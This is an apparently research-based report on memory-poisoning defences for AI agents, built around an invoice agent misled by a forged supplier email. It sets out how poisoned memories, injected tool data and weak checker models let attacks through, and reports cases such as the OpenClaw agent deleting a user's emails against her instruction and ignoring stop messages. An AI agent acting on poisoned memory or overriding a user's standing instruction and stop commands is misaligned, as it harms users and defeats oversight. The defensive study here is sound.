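These twelve outcomes follow from the arithmetic and match the ones Ouyang and Hou report. A higher threshold weakens the protection because it discards more links. Ouyang and Hou recommend a τ of at most 0.10 for chains of five, but 0.10 is just the highest value they tried that works, and any value below 0.216 would work. A team that tested only a single link would have concluded that 0.50 was safe.

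If a nightly pass rewrites E every night, E's chain gains a link each time. On this schedule, the twentieth link would have a weight of about 0.001, so the label would remain only if the threshold were practically zero.

A real judge might not behave this way. It compares each entry with its immediate parents, and the fifth paraphrase can be as close to the fourth as the first was to the original. NeuroTaint compares an action with the original source, so fading is more plausible there. The decay rate of 0.7 is an assumption in a script, and nobody has measured the real one.

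### What the experiments tested

For their main results, Ouyang and Hou wrote a harness, a test program that scripts the attacker's texts and the agent's behaviour without using a language model. It covers three kinds of poisoning. In the first, a writer with no registered key adds a harmful entry. In the second, the entry arrives by a route the agent accepts, so it carries a valid signature. In the third, the agent reads outside text and summarises it into an entry of its own, as it did with C. The lineage version used Coarse.

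| Defence | Unregistered writer | Accepted route | Agent's own summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures alone | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures and lineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Signatures fail in the last two columns because they only prove who wrote an entry, and the agent did write C. They don't show what the agent drew on when writing it. The lineage version also allowed all four harmless tasks in the harness, including two that used outside documents to answer ordinary questions. A cruder defence that withheld stored memories also blocked the three attacks, but it failed all four harmless tasks.

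These results confirm that the rule behaves as the theorem predicts. Ouyang and Hou also ran a smaller test with real models, in which the agent summarised an outside vendor's document in one session and read only the summary in the next. With no defence, gpt-5.3-codex made the forbidden tool call in 5 of 20 trials, and gpt-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. Neither made it with lineage switched on. gpt-5.2 never made the call under any defence. The samples are small, so even after 0 calls in 20 trials, the true rate could be as high as 16%.

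Ouyang and Hou then used six pairs of banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public test of whether agents resist instructions hidden in their data. Each pair combined one of three user requests with one of two attacker goals. Under the standard attack, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in one pair with no defence, one with signatures alone, and none with lineage. They then made the agent gullible by having it treat records in tool results as trusted instructions.

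| Defence, with the gullible agent | Attacker succeeds | User's task completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Signatures alone | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Lineage, refusing the payment | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Lineage, replacing the suspect detail | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

This is encouraging for the gate, the program that checks each payment. It is weak evidence for tracing, because AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions and the test took its trusted payment details from the benchmark's answer key. A real deployment would have to get those details from a source such as a bank's invoice records or a contact list.

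### The default when no link is strong

MemLineage marked F as trusted in the example because it gives level 0 to any entry without a strong parent. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this risk and tested it in the harness. With τ at 0.3, the forbidden action went ahead when an outside parent had a weight of 0.20 and trusted parents had strong links. When the outside parent had a weight of 0.50, the gate blocked the action. The action also went ahead when the software recorded no parent at all.

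Ordinary faults can have the same effect. When the software can't reach the judge, it assigns a low weight, which removes the label under Ouyang and Hou's default rule. That makes a low weight the unsafe choice, although they describe it as the safe one. A memory that lost its metadata would also be treated as trusted. After IBM's merging code dropped provenance fields, Jayaram and colleagues concluded that every earlier stage must preserve any field that a later stage filters on. This applies to a payment gate, because it filters on such a field.

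MemLineage has a stricter setting that closes this gap by refusing sensitive actions based on an entry with no recorded parents. But it also refused one of the four harmless tasks, in which the agent followed an instruction the user had stored directly. An instruction like A has no parent entry either, so the user would have to confirm it again, or the software would have to link it to the original message.

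*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite default and gives an entry with missing provenance the lowest trust level, "unknown". It also assigns a trust level to each claim rather than to the whole entry, so the half of E about the bank account would be only as trustworthy as the email, while the half about past approvals would keep the level of B. Where it can, the software matches an action to a claim by exact details, such as an account number. If several entries match, it uses the least trusted.

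A payment in this system requires a recorded confirmation from the user, which provides the missing way to clear a label. The record comes from a click in the interface, so a note containing the words "user confirmed" has no effect. Each confirmation applies to a particular user, action and target, and can have an expiry date or a limit on the amount. After calling Acme, Dana could confirm its new account once, and the agent could pay routine invoices from then on.

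Xu and colleagues had several language models write the memories and tested whether an agent acted on them. With memories from Qwen2.5-14B and no defence, 93% of their synthetic attacks led to the unauthorised action. Their gate prevented all of these actions and still allowed those that a user had confirmed. This result assumes that the platform labels every source, confirmation and risk correctly. For an overseer, their default is better for payments, because a missing link leads to a phone call instead of a transfer to a stranger.

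### The cost of labelling everything

Treating every doubtful entry as untrusted can make an agent useless. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Memory Becomes Authority* with 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task, but the agent should act on the claim only in the history where the user states it. In the other history, the claim comes only from a source that can't authorise the action, such as a tool's output.

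Zhan and colleagues first tested how seven ways of writing memories, each run on seven models, handled these histories. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some unauthorised claims appeared in memory to have the user's authority. The remaining combination stored no unauthorised claims. They then gave seven models the finished memories under different labelling schemes.

| What the agent sees | Forbidden actions taken | Permitted actions taken |
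| --- | --- | --- |
| The bare claim | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in the wording | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The bare claim, with the label of the least trusted source in the whole history | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The bare claim, with the correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |

When claims were stored without their source, the agents could not tell the two cases apart. Keeping a phrase like "given in the email of 4 May" helped only a little. Labelling each claim by the least trusted source in its history stopped the forbidden actions but also nearly all the useful ones. Coarse labelling would cause much the same problem in a consolidation pass that reads the whole store at once, because a single supplier email would mark every new entry as external. Giving each model call a smaller group of notes would limit how many entries one email affects.

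Correct labels did not stop every model from taking the forbidden action. GPT-5.4 mini still took it in 33.1% of cases when it saw the bare claim with a correct label. This is a good reason to have a program enforce the label, as MemLineage and Xu and colleagues do.

Zhan and colleagues also tried to produce the labels automatically. The model Qwen3.7-Max picked the message that mainly supported each memory, and a program turned that message's role (user, assistant or tool) into a label. Across 4,453 memories, 98.7% of these labels matched the reference, and 0.6%, or about 27, rated the memory as more trustworthy than the reference did. In the complete pipeline, forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while permitted actions went from 139 to 140 of 350.

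MemLineage has no comparable evidence for its judge. All its published results for the judge come from preset scores, so they don't show how often a live model would miss C as a source of E or wrongly name another note as one. The experiment by Zhan and colleagues suggests that a live model can do this kind of work, but each of their test claims had one source that established all of it, whereas E has two sources. A model that had to pick a single main source might choose B, and the record would then omit the email. Splitting E into its two statements and finding a source for each would avoid this.

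### Memory written into the model's weights

These methods all label pieces of text, but some memories are not stored as text. Google Research's post *The sleep framework* (27 October 2026) presents a way for a model to keep new knowledge in its weights, and *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. Some layers of the model change quickly during use and others slowly. Before a fast layer updates, the software adds a small set of new weights to a slower one. The old version of the model generates text, and the software trains the new weights until the enlarged model imitates the old one. It then clears the small sets of weights that earlier rounds of this process had added to the fast layer.

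In a second stage, which Behrouz and colleagues also call dreaming, the model writes its own practice material from what it has recently read. The software trains a copy of the model on each sample and rewards those that improve the copy's performance. While the model writes, the software switches on a randomly chosen part of the network to mix in unrelated knowledge.

In tests, the method improved a model's answers to questions about passages it could no longer see. The model answered 31.9% of the questions correctly before it had learned the passages. After sleep, it answered 48.9% correctly when it had learned one passage at a time, and 46.2% when it had learned 200 together. Without the dreaming stage, those scores were 35.7% and 36.2%.

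If the invoice agent learned this way, Acme's new account would be spread across matrices of numbers, along with everything else the agent had learned since its last sleep. There would be no entry E to open, and comparing the weights before and after would only produce more numbers. Existing methods for estimating how training examples affect a model's answers might lead to a dream and not to the email behind it, because the model generates much of the training text itself. A trust label could only cover the new weights as a whole, so one outside email among the sessions would make all the new weights untrusted.

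An overseer of such a system could still save the sessions, the generated text and a copy of the weights from each sleep, then ask each copy which account to use for Acme. The answers could show between which two sleeps the account changed, but not which session in that interval supplied the new one. Details like bank accounts are much easier to audit in text entries.

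## Checking that a memory says no more than its sources

Suppose the software traces E correctly and lists B and C as its sources. E still goes further than they do, because it adds approval for future invoices and an instruction to pay into the new account. An overseer must therefore check separately whether an entry has listed sources and whether those sources support its full meaning. A short program can detect a missing link, but judging meaning requires reading the text. Researchers have tried using a second language model, the checker, for this. In recent tests, checkers accepted most sound entries but also most unsound ones.

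### The claims inside A2, E and F

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, treat a stored memory as a conclusion that has to follow from earlier conversations. They split each entry m into a set O(m) of the claims, relations and qualifications it contains. The entry counts as supported by the evidence only if every member of the set does:

supported(m) = 1 if the evidence supports every o in O(m), and 0 otherwise.

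"The user moved to Boston because of the new job", for example, needs evidence of the move, of the job, and of the job being the reason for the move. Applied to the invoice example, the method gives this list:

| Entry | Claim that needs support | Support in the old notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A2 | Dana decides on large invoices | A implies it |
| A2 | She approves most of them | None |
| E | Acme's past invoices were approved | B |
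| E | Its future invoices are approved too | None |
| E | Acme has a new account | Only the email, through C |
| E | The agent should pay into that account | None |
| F | Suppliers send payment details by email | C, for one email from one supplier |
| F | Those details are reliable | None |
| F | This holds for suppliers in general | None |

The transcripts might supply some of the missing support. If they show Dana approving 45 of 50 large invoices, they fully support A2. But A2 would still be a bad replacement for A, because it leaves out the duty to ask her. Splitting an entry into claims can expose what a pass added, but it can't reveal omissions like this one.

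### Sound entries with incomplete citations

Liu and Zhao's audit procedure, DerivAudit, compares an entry with two sets of evidence. The narrow set contains only the passages that the model cited when it wrote the entry. The wide set also includes up to 12 passages that a keyword search finds in the earlier conversation, with a limit of 16 passages in all. It leaves out anything later than the entry, and it leaves out other stored memories because two notes drawn from the same conversation are not independent evidence.

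They applied it to 400 unedited memory entries written by language models. Half came from LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations, and half from the simulated conversations that Chen, Niu and colleagues built for *HaluMem* (2025), a test of memory errors. Two model instances labelled each claim, and a third settled disagreements without being shown which instance had given which label. Human reviewers agreed with 96.0% of the labels in a sample.

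The citations were insufficient for 42.5% of the LoCoMo entries and 51.0% of the HaluMem entries. A search of the wider history found the missing support for about 60% of these, so most of the apparent failures were incomplete citations. About a fifth of all entries still lacked support, though some of those may also be sound, because a search limited to 12 passages can miss the right one.

The wider history can also contain evidence against an entry. According to one memory, a man named Tim had been learning the violin for about four months, and the cited passages seemed to support this. The fuller conversation showed that he had been playing the piano again for four months and was only now learning the violin. For the invoice agent, a search for other mentions of Acme's account might find Dana's phone call confirming it, or a warning from Acme about forged emails.

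### What the checkers let through

Liu and Zhao then had three models decide whether to accept each of the 391 entries with a settled label, of which 313 were supported and 78 were not. In the third setting, the prompt also listed the claims in the entry.

| Checker | Evidence | Unsupported entries accepted | Supported entries accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | Citations only | 84.6% | 90.4% |
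| Qwen3-30B | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Wider history and list of claims | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Citations only | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Wider history and list of claims | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Citations only | 83.3% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Wider history and list of claims | 88.5% | 97.4% |

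Providing more of the history helped all three models accept sound entries whose citations were incomplete. Gemma's acceptance rate for these entries rose from 58.0% to 95.5%. But the extra evidence also led Gemma and Llama to accept more unsupported entries.

These figures show that a checker's acceptance is weak evidence that an entry is supported. With the wider history, Llama accepted 375 entries, of which 70, or 19%, were unsupported. The share among all 391 entries was 20%, so an accepted entry was hardly more likely to be supported than an unchecked one. Rejections were more informative. In its best setting, Gemma rejected 51 entries, of which 32 were unsupported. All three checkers are fairly small open models, and a stronger one would probably do better, but a team would have to measure that before relying on it.

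### The distributed-evidence paradox

Many valid memories combine facts from different conversations, so a checker has to combine them too. Liu and Zhao found that doing so makes the checker easier to fool. They call this problem the distributed-evidence paradox and isolated it with 70 sets of four matched cases. Each set covered the four combinations of a valid or invalid entry with relevant passages that were either together or scattered through the history. In the invalid cases, the history contained plausible facts but nothing that established the connection between them.

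When the facts were scattered, Qwen caught only 8.6% of the invalid entries if it judged each entry as a whole, and 11.4% if it also had the list of claims. Length and distance do not seem to be the main cause. When Liu and Zhao replaced the plausible facts with irrelevant passages of the same length in the same positions, Qwen accepted between 0% and 10% of the invalid entries, depending on the method, compared with 65% to 88% before. It also detected when they removed the evidence that a valid entry needed. It failed when the sources contained all the facts but did not connect them. E has the same structure, since the approvals are in one note, the account is in another, and no source connects them with an instruction to pay.

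Checking each simple claim separately makes this worse. In another test, with 512 constructed entries, Qwen detected 60.8% of unsupported connections when judging the whole entry but only 16.5% when judging the simple claims one by one. Gemma's detection rate fell from 93.7% to zero. If two entries contain the same claims and differ only in how they connect them, a checker given only the claims must give both the same score. The list of claims for E must therefore include "the agent should pay into that account" as a separate claim.

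Longer lists can also make a checker reject supported entries. Liu and Zhao took supported entries and asked the checker to verify four additional claims that they already knew to be true. The entries had not changed, but Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen's barely changed, from 99.4% to 98.1%, although its confidence dropped for nearly every entry. Liu and Zhao suggest that each extra check adds some doubt. Gemma and Llama give nearly all-or-nothing verdicts, so the added doubt can turn a yes into a no.

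Part of the fall may have a simpler explanation. The added claims came from other entries about the same conversation, but the evidence in the prompt stayed the same. The passages the model was reading may not have supported some of those claims, which would make "no" a reasonable answer. Either way, a team should list only the claims the entry itself makes and supply evidence for each one.

### Notes that sound surer than the user did

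A claim can also gain authority when the agent first writes it down. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, measured this with a benchmark called PASB. In each of its 1,600 tasks, a user makes a doubtful claim during a first chat. The software then wipes the conversation, and the agent answers three neutral questions in a new chat using only its own notes. In one task, the user complains that decluttering destroys personal history and says they favour "Sentimental Archiving". The agent notes this as the user's preferred method. Later, when the user wants a decluttering guide for a client, the agent tells the client to catalogue every item.

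Across sixteen models and two personal-agent programs, 38.8% of runs produced a saved note that gave the user's claim more authority than the user had given it, by recording a passing opinion as a stable preference, a background fact or a procedure for future use. In 25.0% of runs, the note left out the source, the uncertainty or the fact that the claim was only the user's view.

The failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not, averaged over four measures of how far later answers relied on the claim. Agents save a claim more readily when the user presents it as settled, which could explain some of the gap, but a 28.4-point gap remained between runs of the same task with and without a saved claim. Newer models failed less often overall. For the latest generation in four model families, the rates were 40.8% with a saved claim and 16.8% without.

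Mao and colleagues' categories cover the promotion of C's report to a payment procedure in E, but not the demotion of a rule in A2. An overseer has to check for both.

Memory products can remove doubt in the same way. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two of them, mem0 and LangMem, a hedged remark that a colleague had become an administrator. Both stored it as fact in every test, while a store that kept messages word for word never did. Kwon then gave different wordings of the false claim to an agent that decided on access requests. With "Alice's clearance is admin", all five models wrongly granted access in 81% of cases. When the claim was described as never verified, they granted almost none. Naming a source made little difference to most of the models as long as the wording was confident. These were small, hand-built scenarios, but they suggest that losing a phrase like "given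 in the email of 4 May" matters less than losing a word like "unconfirmed". When the agent could also consult a reliable staff directory, the three models tested made the right decision every time. The company's supplier file could provide the same kind of check for Acme's account.

Kwon's later paper, *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), tests whether doubt survives better when notes put the source and certainty in labelled fields rather than in brackets. A model condensed several notes into a very small space. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived in 30.3% of cases with labels and 14.4% with brackets. With Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed remark longer did not help. Labels are a simple improvement, but even with them Haiku lost the doubt, or the whole claim, about 70% of the time. A status field that the pass cannot edit avoids this.

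Kwon also tried using fixed rules instead of a model to spot lost hedges and attributions. The rules caught only about half of them, because people can express doubt in so many ways. In a small pilot, a model restored the missing doubt in eight of ten notes. The next round of compression removed it from all four notes that had it in brackets and from one of the four that had it on a labelled line. The check therefore has to run on the text that the agent will read.

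### Drift over repeated rewriting

A nightly pass gives each entry many chances to change. Liu and Zhao followed memories through repeated extraction and consolidation and counted changes in an event's timing and in its certainty, meaning whether it is planned, possible or real. In one change of certainty, a model turned a woman's hope of founding a sports academy into the statement that she "is actively building" it.

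| Writer | Change | At first extraction | By round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | Timing | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma | Certainty | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen | Timing | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen | Certainty | 12.0% | 92.6% |

Liu and Zhao call these trends descriptive rather than causal. The writer's settings, the breadth of its citations and the set of entries also varied between rounds, so the rise does not measure the effect of rewriting alone. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found in independent tests that agents that kept consolidating their experience improved briefly or levelled off and then got worse, in some cases performing worse than the same agents without memory. The order and grouping of the updates also changed the resulting memories.

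Drift is hard to see from one night to the next because each version of a memory looks like a fair paraphrase of the one before. "Ask Dana before paying" could become "Dana reviews large invoices", then "Dana usually approves large invoices", and finally "large invoices are usually approved". A checker should compare the newest version with the user's original message, so the team has to keep that message and a link to it.

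### Checking the whole transition

None of these comparisons would detect the deletion of D, because a deleted entry leaves no claims to compare. *TrustMem* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole step from the old store to the new one. Its verifier, a language model, receives the new material, the agent's edits, and the affected entries before and after the edits. It assesses whether the new store keeps the important new information (coverage), whether valid old entries survive (preservation), and whether the sources support everything added or changed (faithfulness). It then gives the step a score between 0 and 1.

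The corresponding errors are omission, corruption and hallucination. Yang and colleagues give an example of corruption in which, according to the source, none of a church's mosaics survived and a visitor later left a description. Another system's memory recorded that the visitor described the mosaics as lively and covering the walls. In an example of hallucination, an agent read sample commands such as "add new email to contacts" and recorded that the user had carried them out.

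For the invoice pass, the preservation check should catch the loss of A's duty to ask and the deletion of D, and the faithfulness check should catch E and F. The verifier would also need the date of the pass to see that D was still in force.

Yang and colleagues used the scores to train a small model to write better updates. In their test, 8.08% of its updates contained a serious omission, 0.14% a corruption and 0.01% a hallucination. These rates were 40.1%, 79.1% and 50.0% lower than those of the best competing system for each type of error. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, and its criteria were much like those used in training. It may have been lenient, since one of the paper's showcase memories places an Australian air base "near Edinburgh", a detail missing from the source text printed beside it.

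Results are weaker on HaluMem, a benchmark that compares a system's memories with a list of what it should have stored and changed, and scores extraction, updating and question answering separately. Yang and colleagues' model made 46.8% of the required updates correctly and missed 48.6%. Chen and colleagues had earlier tested several memory products on the same data, and the share of correct updates ranged from 5.2% to 62.1%. Under 2% of updates were wrong for every product, but Chen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of reliability, because so few updates reached the stage where they could go wrong. An overseer who counts only false statements could rate a system highly even though it failed to record that Lee is standing in for Dana.

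### What a checker may pass, flag or block

The most direct use of a checker is as a gate that decides what enters the store. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) have a model rate five times, from 0 to 1, how strongly the context supports a new fact, and admit the fact if the average is at least 0.7. They tested the gate on sets in which half the facts were false. With short synthetic texts, only 1.2% of the admitted facts were false. With real conversations, the figure was 34.1% in one set and 36.7% in another, even though Zhang and Li had already put the correct version of each fact into the agent's memory. In the first of these sets, the gate admitted 15 of 50 false facts. It also rejected 21 of 50 true ones, mostly because the conversation only implied them.

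Asking ten times instead of once improved precision by at most two points on the synthetic texts, presumably because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Zhang and Li recommend the gate for facts drawn from documents and tool results rather than from long conversations. They also warn that users may mistake filtered memory for verified memory. The gate would admit C, because the email of 4 May does give a new account.

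On this evidence, a model's approval should be enough only for entries that could do little harm if they were wrong, such as a note about how a supplier formats its invoices. A program can also approve edits that cannot change a memory's meaning, such as removing an exact duplicate while keeping both sources on record.

When a model rejects an entry, the entry should be flagged for a person rather than discarded. In Liu and Zhao's tests, removing a memory that a question depended on raised the failure rate by 93 to 99 percentage points, which was at least as harmful as supplying a distorted one. The checker should also flag changes of timing, certainty or kind even when it considers the new text well supported, since A2 could pass a support check and still remove a rule. Which method to use depends on the model. Checking every claim and connection separately caught 29.1% of unsupported connections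 with Qwen and 98.7% with Gemma, so a team should test the methods on entries whose faults it already knows.

A program should block edits using exact rules that do not depend on a model's reading of the text. It can hold back an edit that replaces or deletes a user's instruction before its end date, an entry with no recorded source, or a payment detail that traces back to an outside email and has no recorded confirmation. These rules would stop all four edits of the invoice pass, as long as F has no recorded source. If the pass had cited the email as F's source, the rules would let F through, and only the checker's doubtful judgement could keep it from reaching the agent. While an edit is on hold, the old entry should stay active, so the agent still asks Dana, or Lee until 1 June.

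## How people review the edits, and how to test the review

A person must decide on every edit that a rule blocks or a checker flags. People also need to read some of the other edits, because the checkers that Liu and Zhao tested accepted most unsupported entries. Nobody has time to read a whole store after every pass, so a workable review covers all of the most dangerous edits and a random sample of the rest, and includes occasional tests of how many bad edits the reviewer misses.

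### From the held store to a decision

The team first withholds the new store from the agent, which keeps using the old one. Dreams makes this easy because it writes its output to a separate store. If the software edits notes in place, the team can run the pass on a copy.

A program then compares the two stores and uses the lineage links to put each new entry next to the ones it replaced. A deleted entry gets its own row, with the old text on one side and a blank on the other, because a reviewer who reads only the new store would never see it.

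Grouping the edits by kind lets the reviewer ask the same question many times in a row, which is quicker than switching between questions:

- Rewrite: does the new text allow anything that the old text forbade?
- Merge: does any source connect the statements that the merge connects?
- Deletion: was the entry still in force on the day of the pass?
- Addition: where did this come from?

Next, the reviewer ranks the edits by risk and opens the sources of the riskiest ones. The reviewer reads the user's original message or the email itself, not just the pass's description of it, because that description may contain the same mistake as the entry.

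The reviewer then approves, amends or rejects each edit. These options are already common for agents' actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes software from LangChain, a maker of agent tools, that lets people approve, edit or reject each tool call. In a memory review, an amendment is itself a memory edit, so the audit trail should name the reviewer as its author. Rejecting a merge restores all the entries that were merged.

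After the last decision, the program compares the stores again in case somebody applied a decision wrongly. It also carries over any notes that sessions wrote to the old store during the review. The team attaches the new store to the agent only after both steps are finished.

### An instruction lost from an email agent

The loss of a standing instruction belongs at the top of the ranking, and an incident from February 2026 shows how much can depend on one sentence. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own computer. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (her post is reproduced in Willison, 2026). It began deleting emails anyway. A screenshot shows that it continued while she sent it messages to stop over several minutes, and she had to run to the computer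 to end it.

Yue said her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction was lost. When a session grows too long for the model to read at once, the software compacts it by having a model summarise the older messages, then continues from the summary. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

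The reports differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails. The explanation of the cause relies on Yue's account, and she was not certain of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one.

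An experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes her explanation more plausible. The researchers gave an agent a similar inbox and the same condition, then let the session run until the software compacted it. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails without permission before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30. The summary had left out the condition in 28 of those 30. When the researchers restated the condition after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so keeping a rule in an agent's context does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

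*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes compaction, which rewrites the working context, from consolidation, which rewrites memory. Compaction happens in the middle of a task, when nobody is waiting to review the summary, and its direct effects end with the session. A consolidation pass runs between tasks, so there is time for a review, but a bad edit can affect every later session.

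An instruction kept in a memory file is fairly safe from compaction, because the agent can read the file again. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that agents could use files on disk to recover most of what compaction removed, except for rules that existed only in the compacted context. A consolidation pass rewrites the memory files themselves, so if it changes an instruction, the agent has no better copy to go back to.

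### Which edits to read first

Reviewers should read in full every change that removes a standing instruction, involves an entry derived from an outside source, rewords a duty as a habit, or deletes anything else.

The evidence for putting instructions first comes from compaction, but it probably applies to consolidation too, since a model does the condensing in both. In real programming sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid about six times more often than descriptions of what to build. On another set of tasks, with three rules against cheating, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Models seem more likely to drop limits on how they do a task than information that helps them finish it.

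Tests of consolidation by Zhan and colleagues provide direct evidence on outside sources. New memories kept an average of 26.0% of the claims that the user had not authorised, and 17.8% of all such claims ended up with more authority than their source had. This means about two in three of the surviving claims gained authority. An entry with no recorded source belongs in the same group as entries from outside sources, because nobody can rule out that an outsider supplied it.

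When an edit turns an instruction into a description of a habit, a reviewer can easily overlook the loss because the new entry mentions the same people and amounts. A program can help by flagging edits that remove words like "ask", "before", "never", "only" or "until". It will flag some harmless edits and miss some bad ones, so it should only move edits up the reviewer's list, never approve them.

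Deletions are also hard to notice. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the altered papers to several AI systems for review. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions of information. Unlike those systems, memory reviewers can see the old text, but only if the display gives deletions their own row.

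Applied to the invoice pass, the ranking gives this order:

| Edit | Why it ranks here | What the reviewer opens | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rewritten as A2 | An instruction has gone and a habit has taken its place | The user's original message | Reject; A comes back |
| D deleted | It was an instruction, in force until 1 June | The message about Dana's absence | Reject; D comes back, with its end date in a separate field |
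| B and C merged into E | It descends from an outside email and concerns a payment | The email, then a call to Acme on a number already on file | Amend; B and C come back as separate entries, with C marked "unconfirmed" |
| F added | It has no recorded source | The transcripts, if anything in them resembles it | Reject |

If the reviewer finds A2 useful, it can stay in the store next to A, as an observation about Dana and not as a replacement for the rule.

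A reviewer who judges edits one at a time might reject E as unsafe but accept F as a harmless generalisation, and the next pass could then use F to justify trusting the email again. It helps to read everything the store now contains about payments together before attaching it.

### How many of the rest to read

Suppose a larger pass makes 200 edits. The reviewer can read a random sample and draw a conclusion about the whole. If 5% of the edits were bad, the probability that n random picks would all be good is about 0.95ⁿ. For that probability to be no more than 5%,

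0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

A reviewer who finds no bad edits in a sample of 59 can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all edits are bad. That sample size assumes a very large number of edits. With only 200 edits in total, a clean sample of 51 is enough, because each good edit the reviewer reads leaves a higher share of bad ones among those that remain.

The claim holds only if every edit in the sample is good. If one of the 59 is bad, the reviewer can say with the same confidence only that fewer than about 8% of all the edits are bad. A team that wants to allow for one bad edit has to set the sample size at 93 before the review starts, because reading on until the numbers look better would invalidate the confidence figure.

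But "fewer than 5%" of 200 edits still allows nine bad ones, and a single bad edit can send money to a fraudster. The probability that a sample of 59 contains one particular edit is

59 / 200 = 29.5%.

To have a 95% chance of finding a single bad edit among the 200, the reviewer would have to read 190 of them. If the four invoice edits were among the 200, a sample of 59 would include at least one of them about 76% of the time, but all four less than 1% of the time. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare, expensive mistakes, though it gives a good estimate of how reliable a pass is in general.

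This is why the ranking has to come first. If 20 of the 200 edits fall into the four risky groups, the reviewer reads all 20 and then samples 59 of the other 180, 79 in total. The sample must be random rather than the first 59 rows on the screen, because a pass may handle one supplier after another and make the same mistake throughout one supplier's notes.

In *Palimpsest* (2026), an agent keeps a ledger of what it believes about a physical space, and a person checked samples of its changes, 20 of 76 at one stage and 20 of 51 at the next. A sample of 20 can show whether most edits are right, but even if all 20 were clean, the formula would support only the claim that fewer than about 14% were bad. The reviewer also saw an AI's judgement of each change before giving their own, and agreed with every one. *Palimpsest* acknowledges that this was not an independent, blinded check. In a memory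 review, people should record their own verdict before they see the checker's.

### What drug makers already do

American drug manufacturers have had to keep audit trails for decades under 21 CFR 11.10(e), part of *Controls for closed systems* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The rule requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped trail of every action that creates, modifies or deletes an electronic record, and says changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information". Overwriting A with A2 without keeping the earlier version would break such a rule. The rule is a good model for a company's invoice agent, although it doesn't apply to one.

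The rule barely covers who should read the trail. The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), non-binding guidance from the US drug regulator, recommends that the people who review a record also review the changes to it, much as they would look at crossings-out on paper. For the invoice agent, this suggests that the reviewer should be somebody in finance who knows that Lee is standing in for Dana. An IT administrator could confirm that the log is intact but might see nothing odd about A2.

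The FDA ties review of the audit trail to review of the data. If the regulations require a manufacturer to check the data before releasing a batch of medicine, it has to check the trail by then too. Similarly, a team could review the record of edits to a new memory store before attaching it to an agent. Where the regulations set no schedule, manufacturers should base one on how critical the data is, what controls exist, and how an error would affect the product. So a team might review notes about payments after every pass and notes about invoice layouts once a month.

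The FDA also says that when a laboratory throws out a test result for good reason, the full record must still include the result and the investigation that justified discarding it. Likewise, a rejected memory edit should stay in the audit trail, with the reviewer's reason. The FDA also says reviews must be attributable to a particular person, so reviewers can't sign off on memory edits under a shared login.

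Keeping such a trail is easier than using it. Buta, writing on the blog of the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, complains that many teams consider 11.10(e) satisfied once they log who changed what and when. Under the FDA guidance, the approach should also ensure that "the reliability of the review is proven", and a signature on every batch doesn't prove that the signer would have noticed a problem.

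### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

People miss a lot when they check agents' work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve participants, of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and displays each step it takes. In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the outcome was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect a list of recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices.

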